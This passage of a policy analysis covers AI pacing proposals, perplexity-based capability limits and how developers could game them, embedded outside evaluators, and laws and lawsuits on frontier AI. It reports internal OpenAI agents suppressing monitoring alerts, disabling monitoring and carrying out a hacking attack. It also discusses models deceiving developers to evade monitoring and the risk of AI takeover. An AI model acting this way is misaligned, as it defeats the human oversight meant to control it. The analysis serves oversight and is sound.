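In its proposal of 30 November, OpenAI calls for evolving limits on how smart AI becomes compared with people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

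This goes further than Amodei's proposal in one respect. His thresholds no longer apply once safety has caught up, whereas OpenAI would keep some limit even on a perfectly aligned system. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal an unnatural position for him to be excited about, since he loves technological acceleration. He described it as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

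The first threshold would depend on how well overseers can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI has not said how monitorable a model would have to be before its developer could continue.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's capability thresholds | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether a model is much more capable than its predecessors | Capability, by tests still to be chosen | Perplexity (explained below) and other evaluations |
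| What happens at the limit | No work on successors for 60 to 90 days, except on safety | Regulators block training or deployment until safety catches up | Developers stop until they demonstrate adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | The law sets the wait and a qualified agency can extend it | A qualified agency | Developers agree on standards; no specific role for government |
| How cheating would come to light | Embedded evaluators and audits | The same, plus tests by agencies or licensed third parties | Unspecified |

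### What perplexity measures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers show it text that it has not trained on and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

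log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

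Pachocki gives OpenAI's scores on its main test set, which is the company's own code. The two middle columns below convert these scores, assuming natural logarithms. The probabilities are geometric averages.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37 percent | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40 percent | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
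| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 percent | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51 percent | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks become less useful over time, while perplexity has tracked progress since GPT-2 and works the same way whether people or machines did the research. This matters to him because he thinks AI could produce a surge of improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027, like the one OpenAI saw in mathematics when it moved to a model scoring about 0.76. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

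He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop and check for new abilities before going on, but it also means that nobody can say whether a limit of 0.70 would come too early or too late.

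Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55 percent. Pachocki accepts that near the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits on log-perplexity would then allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

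Perplexity also does not compare a model with people, so OpenAI would need its other evaluations to show directly how far AI has surpassed people.

### How a developer could stay under the limit on paper

A cap on perplexity would reverse developers' usual incentive to make a model look better than it is. They would want it to look worse, and could do this in several ways.

It could change how the model splits up text. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file add up to 800. If the model splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.80. If it splits the file into 900 longer tokens, the score is 0.89, which makes the model look almost as weak as GPT-4, although it predicts the file equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would close this loophole. Some observers have similar worries about OpenAI's own figures, because GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4.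 The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the shape of the published curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

A developer could also leave out training data that resembles the test and get a poor score from a model that is strong at everything else. Companies' training data already differ enough to make honest comparisons hard. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable.

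A developer that reached the perplexity limit could still improve its models through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This is the simplest way around the limit, and it breaks no rule, because perplexity covers only pre-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without improving its perplexity score. A developer could also disguise some pre-training as a later stage, since new methods blur the boundary between them.

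Outsiders could catch most of the cruder tricks if they ran the same secret test on every developer's actual weights and could inspect the training records. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had deliberately trained a model to predict the test text badly. Pachocki's essay does not assign these checks to anyone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

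Perplexity still has advantages over counting chips. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, thinks it is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. It would probably work best as one warning sign among several, alongside tests of finished agents to catch what it misses.

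### Who supports a common pace

The heads of the largest developers welcomed the September essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology blogger Alberto lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the essay's supporters. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto names no supporter from Meta, which would have to accept any limit meant to cover the industry.

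General support for a slower pace commits a company to little, as Google's releases show. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of online commentary. One of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

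President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan, which needs the US government to pass the law, run the agency and negotiate with China.

Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere. When Anthropic first suggested a temporary slowdown, in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a share listing, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) reports both remarks. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, which weakens Marcus's criticism.

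Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says it aims for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws. A month later, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's position in June was between the two. It would have let Congress override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports.

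### China and rivals at home

One objection to slowing down is that China will take the lead if only American developers do so. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models.

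A lead over China can cover the first few waits but not an indefinite series, unless the chip controls slow China down or China accepts similar limits. If each new model makes research 1.7 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets it back about 37 days, so five waits would use up a six-month lead. If each model makes research ten times as fast, just over two waits would use up the same lead.

The United States and China seem unlikely to reach an agreement soon. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. But the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could at least give them some practice in exchanging information.

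American rivals may be no easier to persuade. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Musk later praised Amodei, but the praise doesn't commit him to anything and does little to refute Giansiracusa's claim. The best argument for legislation over a pact between companies is that a law would not need Musk's agreement.

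### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make or sell. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train models beyond a certain score might count as such an agreement, even if they made it for safety. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

A statute would remove most of the problem, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of a deal with its rivals. OpenAI's approach carries more legal risk because it relies on standards that the companies agree among themselves. They could lower that risk by publishing their measurements and leaving each developer to decide how to respond, but then nobody would be bound. Amodei wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because legislation is slow, so the legal risk is greatest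 before a law passes, when a voluntary agreement is most needed.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write them and then shut everyone else out. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. This protects a start-up until it reaches the frontier, when it would have to pay for secure computing clusters, audits and evaluators with a much smaller budget than the incumbents. A capability threshold, however, stops the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Whether the law favoured incumbents would depend largely on how the cost of the safeguards compared with the benefit of that extra time.

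Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Amodei has his own doubts about government. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

His proposals do divide up the work. Licensed outsiders could do the testing, and in Anthropic's June framework a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, so the public would have some protection even if the regulator were lax. These measures protect better against a weak regulator than against one that abuses its power. An official who can extend a wait or block a training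 run could favour one company over another. To prevent this, the law would need deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal.

Mowshowitz worries more about the companies. He supports mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to specify them so that a reluctant developer would find them hard to game.

### Stopping altogether

Some critics think pacing is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If Christiano is right, a 90-day wait that begins after Congress passes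 a law and an agency writes its rules would come too late.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that only the first reason depends on who joins the pause. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined.

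A strict version of either proposal could amount to a pause. Under Amodei's fifth principle, regulators would block a model until safety had caught up, which might never happen. OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Christiano's pause would also end when alignment and security were good enough. He differs from Amodei and Altman mainly in believing that developers have already passed the point where they should stop. Casar and Sanders would go further than any of them, because their ban has no condition that a developer could meet.

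## Outside evaluators and the law

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that developers keep to a common pace, but outsiders are also needed to check that developers follow their existing frameworks. By December 2026, outsiders could see much more inside Anthropic and OpenAI than a year earlier, but hardly any could stop a model.

| Who checks | What they see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
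|---|---|---|---|
| METR, testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release | The model, for ten business days | A summary that Anthropic could edit | Nothing |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report | A less redacted text, a draft internal review, answers to questions | Its own verdict | Nothing |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what in-house risk staff see | Findings without a veto, after narrow redactions | Nothing |
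| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | Models, records and staff that OpenAI agrees to | Their own reports, after redactions | Nothing |
| California's attorney general | Whatever a subpoena or lawsuit can obtain | Court filings | Business practices, if a judge agrees |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents and, if it needs to, the model itself | Enforcement decisions | Sale of a model in the EU |

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

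Until recently, outside testers usually got a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there would have been no pre-release test of it.

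An outsider who reviews a written risk assessment can see the company's reasoning. For Anthropic's February report, METR read five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It was free to find that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But such a reviewer still depends on what the company has chosen to write down.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals whether or not a company is about to release anything.

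### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

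Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the embedded team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

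Anthropic has carried out most of its promise, at least with METR. METR published conclusions the company would not have chosen, including that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research, and this is the clearest sign that the promise was kept. METR also published separate reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, on 20 October and 5 November. The arrangement is weak because Anthropic chose METR and could end it, since no law requires it.

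### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

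On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, who have different tasks and terms.

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. Besides its work on internal use and monitoring, it will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control and whether tests can provoke this.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed, and later to assess its monitoring again. OpenAI describes both assessments as intentions.
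- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for looking inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is an advance on the summer pilot. Apollo's team alone will spend about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for METR and Redwood's two researchers.

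The pilot is still not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, apart from redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore hear only about released models, even though some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 came from unreleased ones.

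Apollo's terms require it to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an unapproved employee who approaches it, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

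The choice of interviewees matters because a problem may be known to only a few people. Suppose 5 percent of a large staff know about one and would mention it. An evaluator who interviews 15 people at random has a chance of hearing about it of

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

If the company picks the 15, the chance could be anywhere from zero to one, and the evaluator can't tell what it is. Internal messages are useful for the same reason, since they record what people said when no evaluator was listening.

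Assessors can at least describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so that readers can tell whether it found no problem or could not investigate.

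Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and have the final say on much of what they examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article criticises appear in the assessors' own announcements. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work. No other outlet is known to have confirmed this, and the article may only be describing the November terms.

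Google DeepMind has promised less. Its framework allows the company to involve outsiders "as needed", but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the framework does not specify when they would be involved, what role they would have or what they would see.

### Who pays, and who might leak

Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The first one it named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. By that standard, and apparently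 by Anthropic's own, Accenture is not independent enough to be an embedded evaluator.

There is a similar doubt about Goodfire, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and a workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment. Donors have committed about $71 million to METR, which makes it easier for METR to turn down a developer's terms.

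The developers' worry about leaks is reasonable. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, someone who has seen how several rival companies train their models would be a valuable target for thieves and recruiters. For this reason, OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

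Developers also want time to fix problems before outside assessors publish their findings. OpenAI included this in the seven principles for assessors that it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when assessors find a hole in a sandbox, which others could exploit, but harder to justify when they find that the company's safety argument is weak.

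Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to give safety frameworks legal weight. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its code of practice, which describes one way to comply.

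| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | A framework for the AI Office; a public summary where needed |
| Binding on the developer | Yes | Yes | Signatories undertake to follow theirs |
| Internal use | Must be addressed in the framework; regular risk summaries go to the state | Largely as in California | Risks during development count, but purely internal models mostly fall outside |
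| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | No | No | Outside evaluation of most models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and three percent of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines of that size from August 2026. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, which no American state agency can do under these laws.

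SB 53 makes it illegal for developers to ignore their published frameworks, but lets them decide what those frameworks say. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for their legal duties, so the promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable under the law. Google DeepMind appears to rely on a single framework, which would make its promise of a safety case before high-risk internal use easier to enforce than any comparable promise from the other two. The arrangement also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they would then have fewer commitments to break.

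SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and it happened during a test of hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. The law should clearly require developers to report an incident that exposes so many failures of containment.

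SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. For an OpenAI employee who is not on the assessors' approved list, that may be safer than approaching an assessor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

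The Accord may still have had an effect. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September in the announcement. When a common standard is weak, a company can aim to meet that instead of its own more demanding promise.

Companies' earlier commitments to the White House, made in 2023, give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept its security measures private would score the same as one that had none, which probably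 explains part of the low average on weights. Still, the results show that outsiders can confirm little when a promise includes no duty to report.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

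CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older and broader than SB 53. They also offer stronger remedies than a $1 million penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

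Bonta counts 80 known incidents and cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If he is right, even an official with a subpoena had trouble finding out what happened, and an evaluator with only a contract would be in a weaker position.

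OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the dispute. Because some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, the case gives other developers a reason to disclose less. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce that problem, because failing to report would also carry a penalty.

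The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs but has so far not announced a case against any of them.

### When developers broke their own rules

The best-documented breaches are small ones that Anthropic itself reported in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In some tests, it had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin its policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Omitting the techniques was the most serious lapse, because it can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and promised to track compliance better.

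An unclear rule led to a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as High in hacking, which triggers its rule on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without those safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the rule for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The watchdog's reading is the more natural one, but a developer that writes a rule, interprets it and judges its own compliance will seldom find a breach. No regulator is known to have ruled on the case.

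### Scoring the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known scorecard. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control altogether.

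In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed only the frameworks. They scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers could improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use.

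Both scorecards depend on the judges' choice of criteria, and a framework written for a young technology will look poor beside the rules for nuclear power. Both also predate Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and all the incidents of 2026. The more basic problem is that they grade documents and disclosures. So does Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which gives the company a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, based mostly on the Claude 4 system card. A developer can earn such points by accurately describing a safeguard that later fails. None of the three would have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, because the published description gave no sign of it and finding it required examining the systems themselves.
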